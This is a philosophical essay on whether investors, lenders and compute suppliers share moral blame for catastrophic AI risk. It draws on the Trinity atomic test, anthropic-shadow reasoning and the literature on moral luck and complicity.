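The benefits of AI also belong in the calculation, but they shrink in the same proportion as the risk. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the system depends on the financier's money, there is the same chance that its medical discoveries do. So if the system's benefits can't justify a 1 per cent risk, a thousandth of those benefits can't justify a thousandth of the risk. Her own profit doesn't shrink. She may make $10 million whether or not her money was decisive, and the smaller her share of the risk, the larger that sum looks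 in comparison. But the people exposed to the risk have no reason to accept her profit as a justification.

The risk each financier adds is a poor measure of blame, however, because these amounts need not add up to the risk they jointly finance. Suppose a system with a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe needs ten equal loans, and only ten lenders are willing. The system needs every one of them, so each adds the full 1 per cent, and the total is ten times the actual risk. If an eleventh lender would replace anyone who dropped out, each of the ten adds nothing, and the total is zero even though they financed the whole system. A method like Kaiserman's avoids both results because it divides a harm among its causes so that the shares total 100 per cent.

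### When capital is plentiful

Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic offered in November, according to Asianet Newsable, so if Eve had cancelled her order, somebody else would have taken her shares. If she is responsible only for the difference her purchase made, she is responsible for almost nothing, and so is every other buyer, though together they gave the company more than $79 billion. If she is complicit in the whole risk, it is no defence that others would have bought the shares. Gardner's reply to the arms dealer applies to Eve, because the purchase was her own act and she did not make it to keep a worse investor out.

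The second answer is better. It would be very odd if fewer people were responsible for a dangerous project because more people wanted to finance it. But plentiful capital weakens the practical case for refusing, since one person's refusal protects nobody. Eve can reasonably care more about avoiding complicity than about the effect of her refusal, but she shouldn't suppose she has made the world much safer.

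Even so, the orders together raised the price, though perhaps no single order did. Anthropic had been marketing the shares at $70 to $78 and sold them at $83, which brought in about $4.8 billion more than the top of that range would have. Large funds that could act jointly should therefore consider what they would achieve by refusing together, not just what each would achieve alone.

Eve's money can help Anthropic even before anyone spends it, though she might also say that the company did not need it. By thezvi's account, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so her money may sit in the bank for some time. But Anthropic has also agreed to spend around $450 billion on cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. A company can make such commitments more easily if it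 has a large reserve, and her money adds to that reserve.

Dan invested in 2021, when far fewer people wanted to finance a small AI company. Without his money the company might have closed or grown more slowly, but he had less reason than Eve to foresee the danger. Eve knows much more than he did, but her money makes much less difference. Ordinary investors will often be in one position or the other, which makes it hard to accuse them of both knowing and contributing a great deal.

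Suppliers of computing power are more likely to have done both. Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on cloud contracts with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft. Few other companies could supply so many machines, and these three understand the technology. They might not care what their customer trains, but Kadish's argument about recklessness suggests that indifference to a known danger is hardly a defence when the wrong is recklessness.

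### Money that lowers the risk

A financier can sometimes make a project safer by paying for it on conditions. Suppose a lender offers to finance the system only if outside experts test it first, and the testing would cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.6 per cent. Whether the loan helps depends on what would happen without it:

| Chance that others would fund the system without testing | Risk without the loan | Risk with the loan | Effect of the loan |
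|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0.9 per cent | 0.6 per cent | 24 million fewer expected deaths |
| 60 per cent | 0.6 per cent | 0.6 per cent | None |
| 50 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 0.6 per cent | 8 million more expected deaths |

When capital is plentiful, a financier's conditions are more valuable, because without them the result would probably be a system that nobody outside the company has tested. But they are also harder to impose, since a developer with seven bidders for every share will not accept demanding terms from one of them. The financier needs to offer something scarce, such as chips, unusually cheap credit, or cash in a year when other investors are afraid to invest.

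The conditions a financier attaches to its money can also increase the risk. Suppose a lender pays in instalments, each due only when the developer reaches an agreed milestone. A revenue target or a more capable model gives the developer a reason to hurry, while an independent safety test gives it a reason to take care. But the test helps only if the developer can fail it and the lender will then withhold the money.

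A lender whose conditions reduce the danger may still contribute to a wrong if the remaining 0.6 per cent risk is unjustified. Lepora and Goodin would call her complicit but allow that she acts rightly on balance. That seems fair, since she has made everyone safer than they would otherwise have been but should still press the developer to reduce the risk further.

Some investors in Anthropic could make a broader version of this defence. The founders told prospective shareholders that they had started the company largely to help the world gain from AI and "avoid its dangers". An investor who believes them may think that buying shares strengthens the most careful developer. She would need evidence that Anthropic lowers the overall risk, which its critics dispute. She also can't combine this defence with the claim that somebody else would have bought her shares and so she added nothing to the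 danger, because her purchase would then have added nothing to safety either.

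## Was there a risk if catastrophe was never possible?

In case 4, hidden steel posts stand between Ben's car and Carla. In the AI version, researchers later prove that the system a lender paid for could never have caused a catastrophe. The lender might then claim to have helped with something that looked alarming but was harmless. Whether this defence works depends on what "risk" means.

### The Trinity test

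On 16 July 1945, the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test in the New Mexico desert. Some of the scientists had worried that the heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to fuse more nuclei until the whole atmosphere had burned. Arthur Compton, one of the bomb project's leaders, thought it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind" (quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

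Calculations reassured them. In a report whose abstract Inside Science reprints, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller explain that heated air loses energy as radiation faster than the reactions can supply it. Where they were unsure, they deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react very readily, and the air still lost more energy than it gained. But they could not rule out a remote possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and they concluded that further work was "highly desirable".

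Häggström treats Trinity as the one real precedent for risking everything on AI. He compares the last sentence of the physicists' report with OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which similarly called for more research. He points out that the people in charge went ahead in both cases.

His account wrongly implies that the physicists wrote their report before the test. They finished it in August 1946, about thirteen months afterwards, so it doesn't show exactly what anyone knew in July 1945, which was probably less. Teller told a colleague in October 1945 that the danger had been greater at the first test, because their conclusions then depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was defending plans for a much bigger bomb, so he had a motive to make the earlier one sound riskier, but his point is plausible.

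We now know that the Trinity bomb could not have ignited the atmosphere. In 1979 two scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory calculated that no explosion could start a self-spreading nuclear reaction in the Earth's air or oceans. Even if the oceans held twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons to ignite them. Trinity did, however, spread radioactive fallout over people living nearby.

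### Three readings of probability

The probability that Trinity would ignite the atmosphere could mean any of three things, and they give different verdicts on the test.

| Reading | What it measures | Probability of ignition | Did the test put the world at risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Objective chance** | How likely the physical facts made it | Zero | No |
| **Evidence available** | How far the evidence of July 1945 supported it | Very small, but not zero | Yes, so the scientists needed a justification |
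| **The agent's own belief** | How likely the person acting thought it was | Different for different people | Yes for anyone who had doubts, and no for anyone who had none |

The belief reading is the least plausible account of risk. In a 1991 interview that undefined314 quotes on an online physics forum, Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical division, recalled that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible". James Conant, a senior administrator who watched the test, saw white light fill the sky and thought for a moment that ignition was happening. If risk were only a matter of belief, the same explosion would have been dangerous when Conant helped to arrange it but not when Bethe did. A developer could also make its work safe by refusing to worry about it. Beliefs matter more to blame, because a person must be aware of a risk to be reckless.

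Bostrom's *Existential Risks* calls the test "the first manmade existential risk", meaning the first threat people had created to humanity's survival or long-term future. This description makes sense on the evidence reading but would be a mistake on the objective reading.

Later accounts of the project mention odds of about three in a million. If the evidence of July 1945 supported that figure, the test's expected death toll was about 7,000 in a world of 2.3 billion people. The figure must also allow for mistakes in the physics. Suppose a calculation shows that ignition is impossible, but one such calculation in ten thousand contains a serious error, and such an error would leave a one in a hundred chance of ignition. The risk is then one in a million. In 1946, before a planned underwater test, the physicist Percy Bridgman similarly doubted that even the best minds could imagine what might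 happen so far beyond existing knowledge.

### If the outcome was settled in advance

The objective reading seems natural in case 4 because the posts kept Carla safe whether or not Ben knew about them. But the same reasoning would also excuse conduct in many other cases.

Suppose the world is deterministic, so that earlier conditions and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. When Ben turned into Carla's street in case 3, his reflexes, the slope of the road and her walking pace already guaranteed that he would miss her. His chance of hitting her was zero, just as it was in case 4. Only drunk drivers who hit a pedestrian would have put one at risk. There would be no pure risks, and the sceptic would need no moral argument to defend the claim that no harm means no wrong.

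Physics may not be deterministic, since some quantum events seem to be truly random. But these events probably don't often determine whether a car hits someone, and people should be able to object to drunk driving without first settling how to interpret quantum mechanics.

A defender of objective risk could appeal to frequencies instead. If twenty in every thousand drivers as drunk as Ben hit a pedestrian, his risk is one in fifty, even in a deterministic world. But that figure depends on which drivers we count. Among drunk drivers who pass pedestrians standing behind steel posts, the frequency is zero. The obvious reason to ignore the posts is that Ben didn't know about them, and that reason depends on his evidence. Frequencies are even less helpful for Trinity, because nobody had ever exploded an atomic bomb before.

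Whether an AI training method produces systems that seek power could be a fixed fact that nobody has yet discovered, as the behaviour of hot nitrogen was in 1945. The risk that criminals will steal a system and misuse it depends on what people happen to do, as the risk from traffic does. Research might prove that the first kind of catastrophe was never possible, but it is much harder to see how it could prove that about the second.

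### Does a risk that depends on evidence do anything to anyone?

The evidence reading treats cases 3 and 4 alike, but it strengthens Perry's argument that risks are not harms. If a passenger told Ben about the posts just before he reached them, the risk to Carla would fall almost to zero, though nothing about her would have changed. This is Rowe's point that a risk that depends on someone's evidence does not affect the person exposed to it.

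Oberdiek answers that the loss is normative, not physical. On the evidence available, Carla could not count the pavement as safe, even though nothing touched her. His example of the bullet that just misses a man's head only partly supports this answer, because one step to the left would have killed the man, whereas Carla could have walked behind the posts all night without being hurt. If she lost an option, it was only in the sense that someone with incomplete information would have advised her against taking it.

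Placani tries to combine the readings by requiring both an objective calculation of the probability and a judgement about which risks matter. She accepts that cautious and adventurous communities may judge differently. She also requires the wrongdoer to succeed in producing a risk. Her account doesn't settle whether Trinity imposed a risk, because the probability is zero when calculated with present-day physics but not with the physics of 1945. Her requirement that the wrongdoer produce a risk also seems to conflict with her view that the gunman insults his victim even if somebody knows that the bullet will miss.

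A critic of AI finance can concede Perry's argument about harm, because complicity depends on whether Ben acted wrongly given what he knew. Some philosophers think that right and wrong depend on all the facts, including those nobody could have known. On their view, Ben did nothing wrong in case 4, although he is still to blame for being willing to endanger Carla. But this view gives Ben no usable advice, because he cannot base his decision on posts he has no reason to believe exist. Similarly, a developer deciding whether to train a system cannot consult research from ten years later.

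### What the lender helped to do

So the developer did impose a risk in the sense that matters for judging its decision. If the evidence made the training run unjustifiable, the developer acted wrongly, and a lender who culpably helped is complicit in that wrong. The later discovery that catastrophe was never possible doesn't change this, because it was not among the lender's reasons for helping.

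Someone who accepts the objective reading will deny that there was any endangerment to share in. They can still accept that a helper commits a wrong of its own by giving risky help, since the lender knowingly paid for something that, as far as it could tell, might have killed everyone.

An investor can know of a danger that the developer does not, and a lender can also fear one that the developer has ruled out. Suppose the developer has an unpublished proof that its system is harmless. A lender who has seen only the frightening public estimates provides the money anyway, hoping for a good return. The lender has been reckless, but on the evidence reading the developer has endangered nobody. The developer would have been wrong to keep quiet if it knew that the lender and the public were needlessly frightened, but that wrong is separate from endangering them.

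"Available" evidence must also include what a person could easily have found out. The Trinity scientists at least did the calculations. If they had skipped them, the air would have been just as hard to ignite, but their decision would have been much worse. A developer that skips an easy and informative test likewise makes a worse decision, even if the test would have found no danger.

### What survival shows

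AI companies have released many models without a catastrophe, which gives an investor some evidence that the risk was small, but not proof. A single release without a catastrophe is very weak evidence.

Suppose we think it equally likely that a training run carried a 1 per cent or a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and then nothing goes wrong. The chance of that was 99 per cent if the risk was low and 80 per cent if it was high. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the risk was 20 per cent is now:

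(0.5 × 0.80) ÷ (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.45

One safe run lowers the probability of the 20 per cent hypothesis only from 50 to about 45 per cent, because even a run that dangerous usually ends well. Our overall estimate of the risk falls from 10.5 to about 9.5 per cent. It takes many more successes to tell the hypotheses apart. After ten safe, independent runs that all carried the same risk, the probability of the 20 per cent hypothesis would be about 11 per cent. But the risk may not stay the same when a developer keeps building more capable systems.

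We can learn more from survival when the uncertainty is about a fixed fact. Before the Trinity test, someone might have put the odds at one in a million that any bomb of that size would ignite the air. The test completely refuted that hypothesis, but it did not show that bombs a thousand times as powerful were safe. Similarly, if an AI system has run for a year without disaster, we can reject the idea that it was bound to cause one within days, but it might still cause one in rare circumstances that haven't yet come up.

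This evidence is useful for the next decision. It cannot show that an earlier decision was justified, because nobody had it at the time.

### The anthropic shadow

Some researchers doubt that we can learn even this much from surviving. If a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be here to notice, so anyone who looks back will find a past without one, however dangerous that past was. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) use the title phrase for the histories that no one could observe. "Anthropic" here refers to the conditions observers need to exist. They argue that estimates based on the historical record systematically understate how often such catastrophes happen.

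The main example concerns giant volcanoes. Suppose an eruption has a one in two chance of occurring before each generation, and life survives only one eruption in ten. Out of a thousand such planets, 500 have no eruption in one generation, 450 have one that kills everything, and 50 have one that life survives. Of the 550 planets that still have life, only 50 have had an eruption, which is one in eleven. Survivors therefore see eruptions 5.5 times less often than they occur.

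Tegmark and Bostrom had argued in 2005 that if observers take 4.6 billion years to evolve, the Earth's survival for that long does not even let us reject, with 99 per cent confidence, the hypothesis that something typically sterilises a neighbourhood like ours every thousand years.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the sum about volcanoes but denies that survivors should multiply what they see by 5.5. They also have to consider how unlikely they were to survive if eruptions were so common. Suppose life has lasted 22 generations, with two eruptions, and compare two hypotheses about the true chance of an eruption in each generation:

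| | True chance 1 in 2 | True chance 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| **Life survives 22 generations** | 2 in a million | 15 per cent |
| **Two eruptions, given that life survives** | 28 per cent | 2 per cent |
| **Both** | 1 in 1.8 million | 1 in 350 |

The middle row favours frequent eruptions by about 15 to 1, which is the effect Ćirković and his colleagues noticed. But survival favours rare eruptions by nearly 80,000 to 1. Together, the evidence supports the lower frequency about 5,000 times more strongly, and that is exactly the frequency the survivors observed. Thomas calls it base-rate neglect to leave out what we should already have concluded from being alive. He makes the same objection to Tegmark and Bostrom, who treat the arrival of observers as background when it is strong evidence that sterilising events are rare.

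The idea of the shadow gets much of its appeal from cases like one Thomas describes, in which a woman fishes with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only big fish, and she learns nothing from this about how many small ones are in the pond. But if she knew that somebody had made the net to catch every fish in that pond, the size of the holes would be evidence that there were no small ones. So what she can learn depends on more than whether she could have caught a small fish.

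Max's game of Russian roulette is a simpler example. Suppose his revolver has a hundred chambers, and Ella's neighbour knows that Max loaded either one round or twenty, with equal probability. The neighbour hears the click through the wall and lowers the probability of twenty rounds to 45 per cent. In the morning he tells Ella everything. She could not have observed her own death, but she now has all the evidence the neighbour has, so it would be very odd for her to stay at 50 per cent while he moved to 45. Thomas makes the same argument using an observer on Mars, who could have watched life on Earth end but should still agree with the survivors about the volcanoes.

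There is still room for dispute, because people disagree about how to reason about which observer they are. Imagine that you know everything about two possible worlds except who you are. One contains ten people and the other a hundred. Learning that you are one particular person, who exists in both, favours the smaller world by ten to one, since you had a one in ten chance of being that person there and a one in a hundred chance in the other. Eruptions affect how many people ever live, so such reasoning could distort estimates of how often they happen. Thomas would match our confidence to the known chances in ordinary situations and not worry about what someone who has forgotten who she is should believe. That seems sensible, because otherwise the odds we give to a coin toss might have to depend on how many people would be born as a result.

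The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* also opposes correcting estimates for the effect, though its author reports being extremely uncertain. Turchin (2022) accepts the effect in *A Pin and a Balloon* and infers that we may live in an unusually fragile world, where a natural catastrophe is long overdue and a small human action could set it off. If Thomas is right, our long survival is evidence against such fragility.

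After a single training run the dispute matters little, because one side would lower the probability of the 20 per cent hypothesis from 50 per cent to 45 and the other would leave it at 50. After ten runs the first side would put it at 11 per cent and the other still at 50, a difference that could easily decide whether someone invests.

Investors can partly avoid the problem by counting near misses, which people survive to record. Thomas's analysis implies that once we know how many eruptions there have been, we learn nothing more about how often they occur from the fact that none was fatal. At most, that fact is evidence that they are less deadly than we feared. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer that has had several serious incidents but no catastrophe.

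## Does blame depend on whether catastrophe happens?

Suppose two lenders, Fay and Gil, each lend two billion dollars to a different AI developer in March, on the same terms and to earn interest. Each has read a risk assessment that gives a one in a thousand chance of a disaster killing ten million people, and each knows that nothing about the project justifies such a risk. Both developers go ahead in September. The system Fay funded does no harm, as in case 3, while the one Gil funded kills ten million people, as in case 5.

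Most people would blame Gil much more than Fay, and many would not blame Fay at all. But Fay did everything in March that Gil did, and neither of them controlled what happened in September. If he is more to blame than she is, that is because he was unlucky.

### Control and results

We usually think people are to blame only for what they can control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) gives the example of a woman who steps on your toes, whom you stop blaming when you learn that somebody pushed her. Yet we also blame people according to results. Nagel's *Moral Luck* (1979) describes a drunk driver whose car swerves onto the pavement. He is to blame for the deaths of any pedestrians in his way, but if the pavement is empty, he and everyone else will reproach him much less, although he was just as reckless. Nagel calls it moral luck when we judge someone for something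 that depends significantly on factors beyond his control.

Nagel distinguishes luck in how our actions turn out, in the circumstances we face, in the character we have and in the causes of our choices. Fay and Gil differ only in the first, which philosophers call resultant luck. He thinks that if we consistently refused to blame people for anything that depends on luck, we would blame nobody, and he doubts the problem has a solution.

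Nagel argues that we can state the verdict in advance, so our harsh judgement of Gil need not come only from shock at the deaths. A parent who has left a baby in a running bath knows, while rushing upstairs, that she has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if it hasn't. In March, Gil could have made the same kind of conditional judgement about his loan.

For cases of negligence and attempts, Nagel suggests that our judgements follow a rough pattern:

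blame = fault × seriousness of the outcome

If we take the formula literally, Fay deserves no blame, but Nagel himself says the lucky drunk driver deserves some reproach. Gil would also be ten million times as blameworthy as an equally reckless lender whose project killed one person. The formula may describe how we tend to react, but it would be hard to defend as an account of what people deserve.

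Good results raise the same problem. Nagel thinks the Decembrists, who rebelled against the Russian tsar in 1825, would have been heroes if they had won, but in defeat bore some responsibility for the punishment of the troops who followed them. But he allows that some acts are "so risky, that no results can make them all right", and Fay's loan looks like one of them. If her system went on to cure a common cancer, that would not seem to vindicate her, because the chance of a cure was already among the benefits in March and did not justify the risk.

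### How a participant should feel

In his essay on moral luck, Bernard Williams imagines a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse than a passenger who saw it from the cab, and he may want to make some kind of amends. Williams calls this feeling agent-regret. Other people will rightly try to console the driver by telling him it wasn't his fault, but they would have doubts about him if he accepted this too easily.

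People can feel agent-regret about actions in which they see themselves as participants, so accomplices can feel it too. Gil should feel something about the ten million deaths that a stranger need not feel and that Fay has no reason to feel. We would think badly of him if he merely wrote off the loan.

Williams also discusses people who stake a great deal on an uncertain project. His version of the painter Gauguin leaves his family to paint in Tahiti. If an injury on the way stops him from ever painting again, his choice was for nothing, but he never learns whether it was a mistake, because only his failure as a painter would show that. A financier is more like Anna Karenina, because whether she was right to leave her husband for Vronsky depends partly on Vronsky. Gil was betting on his developer. If a flood had destroyed the data centre in August, the bet would have come to nothing without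 being shown to be a mistake, but it was shown to be a bad bet when the developer's own system killed people.

But Williams says that even if Gauguin paints masterpieces, the family he abandoned may still have good reason to reproach him. Likewise, Fay's success does not justify her to the people she helped to endanger.

Feeling involved in a wrong is also a poor guide to blame. Nagel notes that many Americans who had opposed the Vietnam War from the start felt compromised by it, although they were not responsible for it and may have contributed only taxes they could not withhold. A nurse whose pension fund held a few shares in Gil's developer might understandably feel much the same after the disaster, but that would not show that she had done anything wrong.

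### Why Fay may be as blameworthy as Gil

Enoch and Marmor deny in *The Case Against Moral Luck* that results affect how blameworthy anyone is. In their main example, Arnold and Brian drive home drunk, and both run a red light. Arnold meets nobody, while Brian kills a pedestrian. Enoch and Marmor accept that Brian's drive was the worse event, just as an earthquake that kills more people is worse than one that kills fewer, but they argue that this does not make Brian more blameworthy. In their view, blame depends on what a person could foresee when he acted, and Arnold and Brian could foresee the same things.

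Brian killed someone and Arnold did not, but the fact that a person's act had a terrible result doesn't settle whether he is to blame for that result. Enoch and Marmor ask us to suppose that the pedestrian had been about to discover a cure for AIDS. Brian would then have prevented the cure, but hardly anyone would hold him morally responsible for millions of further deaths.

They distinguish being blameworthy from being a suitable target for reactions such as anger, punishment and public condemnation. Whether those reactions are justified depends partly on other considerations, such as whether they will deter people and how strong the evidence is. We can therefore have good reasons to treat Gil more harshly than Fay, such as by making him pay the survivors, even if the two are equally blameworthy. Enoch and Marmor point out that someone who loses money on a sensible investment has done nothing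 wrong, but nobody has to give her the money back. It can be fair for her to bear the loss from a gamble she took, and this doesn't imply that losing made her a worse person.

Agent-regret is harder for them to explain, because they accept that Brian ought to feel it and Arnold need not. They suggest it comes partly from doubt about whether one was more at fault than one thinks. In their test case, a hundred people will die unless you pull the right one of two identical handles, and you choose the wrong one. You know for certain that you did nothing wrong, and they find it much less clear that you should feel agent-regret. Such doubt may explain some of Gil's feelings, since he can always wonder whether he should have asked the developer one more question. It doesn't seem to explain the lorry driver's feelings, because he would still feel differently from his passenger even if a camera proved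 that he could not have stopped in time.

Susan Wolf's account, as summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fits the driver's case better. She thinks it is a virtue to take responsibility for the consequences of one's actions beyond what one is to blame for, much as a generous person gives more than justice requires. Gil would show this virtue if he compensated survivors without waiting for a court order and told investigators everything he knew. He can have much more to make up for than Fay even if he behaved no worse than she did in March.

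In later work, Enoch compares moral judgement to judging a basketball coach who must choose a player for the last shot of a tied game. We can ask whether she chose well given what she knew, whether or not the shot goes in. Fay and Gil had the same information and acted the same way.

Saying that two people are equally blameworthy doesn't tell us how blameworthy they are. Fay and Gil each helped to impose an unjustified one in a thousand chance of ten million deaths, an expected loss of 10,000 lives. That is very serious, even in Fay's case, where nobody died, but they are less blameworthy than if they had meant to kill ten million people. It would be a mistake to conclude from their equal blame that Fay is as bad as a mass murderer, or that Gil is no worse than any investor whose project went well.

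### To blame for more, or more to blame

Gil is surely to blame for ten million deaths and Fay is not, so it still sounds wrong to say that he is no more to blame than she is. This objection comes from treating two questions as one. Michael Zimmerman distinguishes the scope of a person's responsibility, which is what she is responsible for, from its degree, which is how blameworthy she is. Gil's responsibility has a wider scope than Fay's, because it includes the deaths, but the same degree.

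*A Modal Solution to the Problem of Moral Luck* gives an example in which two people shoot at a target, knowing that two girls are playing nearby. One of the girls steps out of the bushes, and a bullet kills her. Both shooters are to blame for taking the risk, but only the one who fired that bullet is also to blame for killing her. They are still equally blameworthy, because they took the same risk.

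The distinction suits complicity because an accomplice is always an accomplice to something. Fay is complicit in endangering people, while Gil is complicit in that and, arguably, in the deaths. This difference doesn't make Gil more blameworthy, but it determines what he should apologise for and whom he should compensate.

It also helps when the money comes from many lenders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two pairs of assassins. In the first case, either shot alone would have killed the victim. In the second, the victim was so hardy that it took both shots to kill him. Some theories of causation imply that each assassin contributed more in the first case, and others imply the opposite. Matthew Talbert argues that we don't need to choose between these theories to know how blameworthy the assassins are, so their causal contribution cannot determine their degree of blame.

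If he is right, Gil is equally blameworthy whether his loan turned out to be essential or another lender's money would have been enough, because that difference concerns only what Gil caused. What he expected his money to achieve still matters, since a lender who thinks her loan will probably make a dangerous project possible takes a bigger risk than someone who buys a single share.

### The case for letting results count

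Hartman's *In Defense of Moral Luck* argues that some luck in results, circumstances and character affects how blameworthy people are. On that view, Gil can be more blameworthy than Fay even though they made the same decision.

In an argument set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hartman describes three people who each plan a murder and have one chance to shoot. Sneezy sneezes and can't pull the trigger. Off-Target fires, but a bird blocks the bullet. Bulls-Eye kills her victim. Hartman thinks Sneezy is less blameworthy than Off-Target, even though only luck stopped Sneezy from firing. He argues that if luck can affect blame in that case, it can also make Off-Target less blameworthy than Bulls-Eye.

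Almost everyone wants to treat some luck in circumstances as relevant to blame. Someone who collaborated with the Nazis seems more blameworthy than someone who would have done so but moved to Argentina in 1929. This is a serious challenge to anyone who thinks that luck in circumstances matters but luck in results does not, because they need a reason to treat the two kinds of luck differently.

Dana Nelkin's reply seems the best. She denies that Sneezy is clearly less blameworthy than Off-Target, since Sneezy had made up her mind and was about to fire. The emigrant is a much more convincing example of luck making a difference, but he is not much like Off-Target because he never faced the choice. Like Off-Target, Fay and Gil both made their choice, and they acted on it, so excusing the emigrant gives us little reason to blame Fay less.

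Michael Otsuka gives a different defence of the view that results affect blame. He holds that nobody is blameworthy unless she could have avoided all blame, but that a person who freely takes a wrongful gamble can become more blameworthy if it goes badly. Fay and Gil could both have refused to lend, so on this account Gil has no complaint if the bad outcome makes him more blameworthy. But this shows only that blaming him more might not be unfair, not that he deserves it. Otsuka's reason for thinking he does is that the victim of a wrongful gamble can reasonably feel more resentment than someone who escapes harm. Survivors of the disaster will naturally resent Gil more than the people Fay endangered resent her. But Zimmerman can say that they have more to resent him for without accepting that he is more blameworthy.

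The legal philosopher Michael Moore thinks that "luck" ordinarily means something freakish, so a murderer whose bullet flies straight has not been unlucky, even though he could not control the wind. This helps explain why we don't hesitate to blame successful murderers, but it is less helpful with AI. A one-in-a-thousand disaster is unusual, so Gil could claim to have been unlucky even in Moore's sense. Moore could reply that nothing freakish happened, because the system did what the risk assessment had listed as a possible outcome.

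If results affect blameworthiness, we may also have to wait a long time to know how blameworthy Fay is. Her developer's system could run for twenty years and then cause a disaster, perhaps after she has died. Nagel accepts that some judgements have to wait for the outcome, but it would be strange if Fay's moral record could get much worse after her death.

### Punishment as a lottery

Criminal law usually punishes murder more severely than attempted murder. Lewis, in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, finds this puzzling. In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy with equal malice and effort, and only luck decides whose shot kills. Lewis's answer, quoted in Rock's *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance Leaves Something Out* (2012), is that the practice is a "disguised form of a penal lottery". According to the course notes in Pomona College's *Philosophy of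 Law Fall 2020* (2020), the criminal enters the lottery by firing the gun, chance determines where the bullet goes, and the law gives him a harsher sentence if it hits.

The lottery might be fair because everyone who makes the same attempt runs the same risk of the harsher sentence. Pomona College's *Punishment lottery* notes the objection that two equally guilty people end up with different punishments, and adds that Lewis was undecided. Gil might agree with the objection. But he would have little basis for complaining that he had not agreed to the gamble, since he had been willing to make ten million other people gamble with their lives.

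Lewis's idea can justify treating Fay and Gil differently even if they are equally blameworthy, but it works badly when disaster is very unlikely. Suppose that helping to impose a one in a thousand risk deserves a fine of $1 million. If the law fines only the lenders whose projects end in disaster, the fine has to be $1 billion to impose the same expected penalty. For a one in a million risk that deserved the same $1 million fine, it would have to be $1 trillion, which no lender could pay. Fining every lender who helps to impose the risk would avoid this problem.

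### The contributor's double luck

Once Ben sets off, whether he hits Carla is a matter of luck. Ana is exposed to luck earlier, because once she gives him the keys, she also cannot control whether he drives.

A third lender, Hana, makes the same loan as Fay and Gil on the same information. Her developer's directors cancel the training run before it starts, as in case 2, and she has no influence on their decision. The table shows how the three lenders compare if neither kind of luck affects how blameworthy they are, if only the developer's choice does, or if both do.

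| What affects the lender's blameworthiness | Hana: the developer stops | Fay: the danger passes | Gil: disaster follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither the developer's choice nor the harm** | The same | The same | The same |
| **The developer's choice only** | Less | More | The same as Fay |
| **Both** | Least | More | Most |

The middle row is hard to defend as a claim about how blameworthy the lenders are. It will appeal to anyone who thinks that endangerment is the principal wrong, since Fay and Gil both helped a developer to endanger people and Hana did not. But the developer's choice to go ahead in September, like the disaster, comes after the lender has finished acting. Enoch and Marmor count anything beyond a person's control as luck, whether or not it was likely. By that standard, Hana was lucky that her developer did not go ahead, just as Fay was lucky that no disaster followed.

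A defender of the middle row might say that the developer's choice is different because it is free. Kadish found a similar idea behind the law's reluctance to hold people responsible for what others choose to do. But if people's choices are their own responsibility, that is a reason to hold all three lenders less responsible. It doesn't explain why Fay should be more blameworthy because somebody else chose badly.

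Doubt about whether Hana would have gone through with it can't explain the difference either, because she signed the contract and sent the money. Enoch and Marmor give that explanation for White, who is about to kill Orange when he finds that Green has already done it. They think we blame White less mostly because we can never be certain that he would have killed Orange. Hana is more like Arnold, who drove home drunk and met nobody, than like White.

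So a view that disregards the harm should also disregard the developer's choice. On that view, the lenders in cases 2 and 3 are equally blameworthy. This is easier to accept in an everyday case. Suppose Ana gives Ben her keys on two Fridays and goes straight to bed. On the first he drives home drunk, and on the second he falls asleep before he reaches the car. She is responsible for more on the first Friday, but she would be wrong to think she had behaved better on the second.

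The scope of the lenders' responsibility does differ. Hana is not complicit in endangering anyone, because her developer endangered no one. She is to blame only for giving risky help, as the third view says. Whether we call someone an accomplice therefore depends partly on luck, even if her blameworthiness does not.

None of this makes the developers equally blameworthy. Hana's developer could have gone on but chose to stop. Lewis remarks that leniency towards people who abandon a crime may be easier to understand than leniency towards those who try and fail. The directors have earned that leniency, but Hana has not, because she had no part in their decision to stop.

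If we disregard luck this far, we may have to go further. Many orders for Anthropic's shares must have gone unfilled in November, because investors wanted far more shares than the company offered. If buying those shares was wrong, someone who placed an order and got nothing is as blameworthy as a successful buyer with the same information, because she did everything that the buyer did. Zimmerman would also include someone who had no savings but would certainly have placed an order if she had. He would call her responsible to the same degree, although there is nothing that she is responsible for.

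Blaming people equally for what they would have done in other circumstances goes too far. Nathan Hanna imagines Jenny, who lives in a peaceful, isolated society and has never developed the traits that would help her resist a tyrant. She would collaborate with a regime like the Nazis' if she lived under one, but it seems absurd to find her as blameworthy as a real collaborator. It is more sensible to limit blame to what people have done or tried to do. Eduardo Rivera-López gives a reason for treating luck in circumstances differently from luck in results. If we disregarded all luck in circumstances, we couldn't hold anyone responsible for anything, but we can disregard luck in results and still judge what people chose. Hartman replies that this assumes we should accept moral luck only when we have to, which is part of what is in dispute.

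### What the experiments show

If blaming people by results is a mistake, psychology may help explain why we make it. Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery (2019) asked people to judge scenarios that differed only in their outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants who compared two scenarios side by side tended to call the agents equally blameworthy. In related studies, where each participant read only one scenario, those who read about a more harmful outcome blamed the agent more. They also judged the agent more negligent, which accounted for nearly all of the difference in blame.

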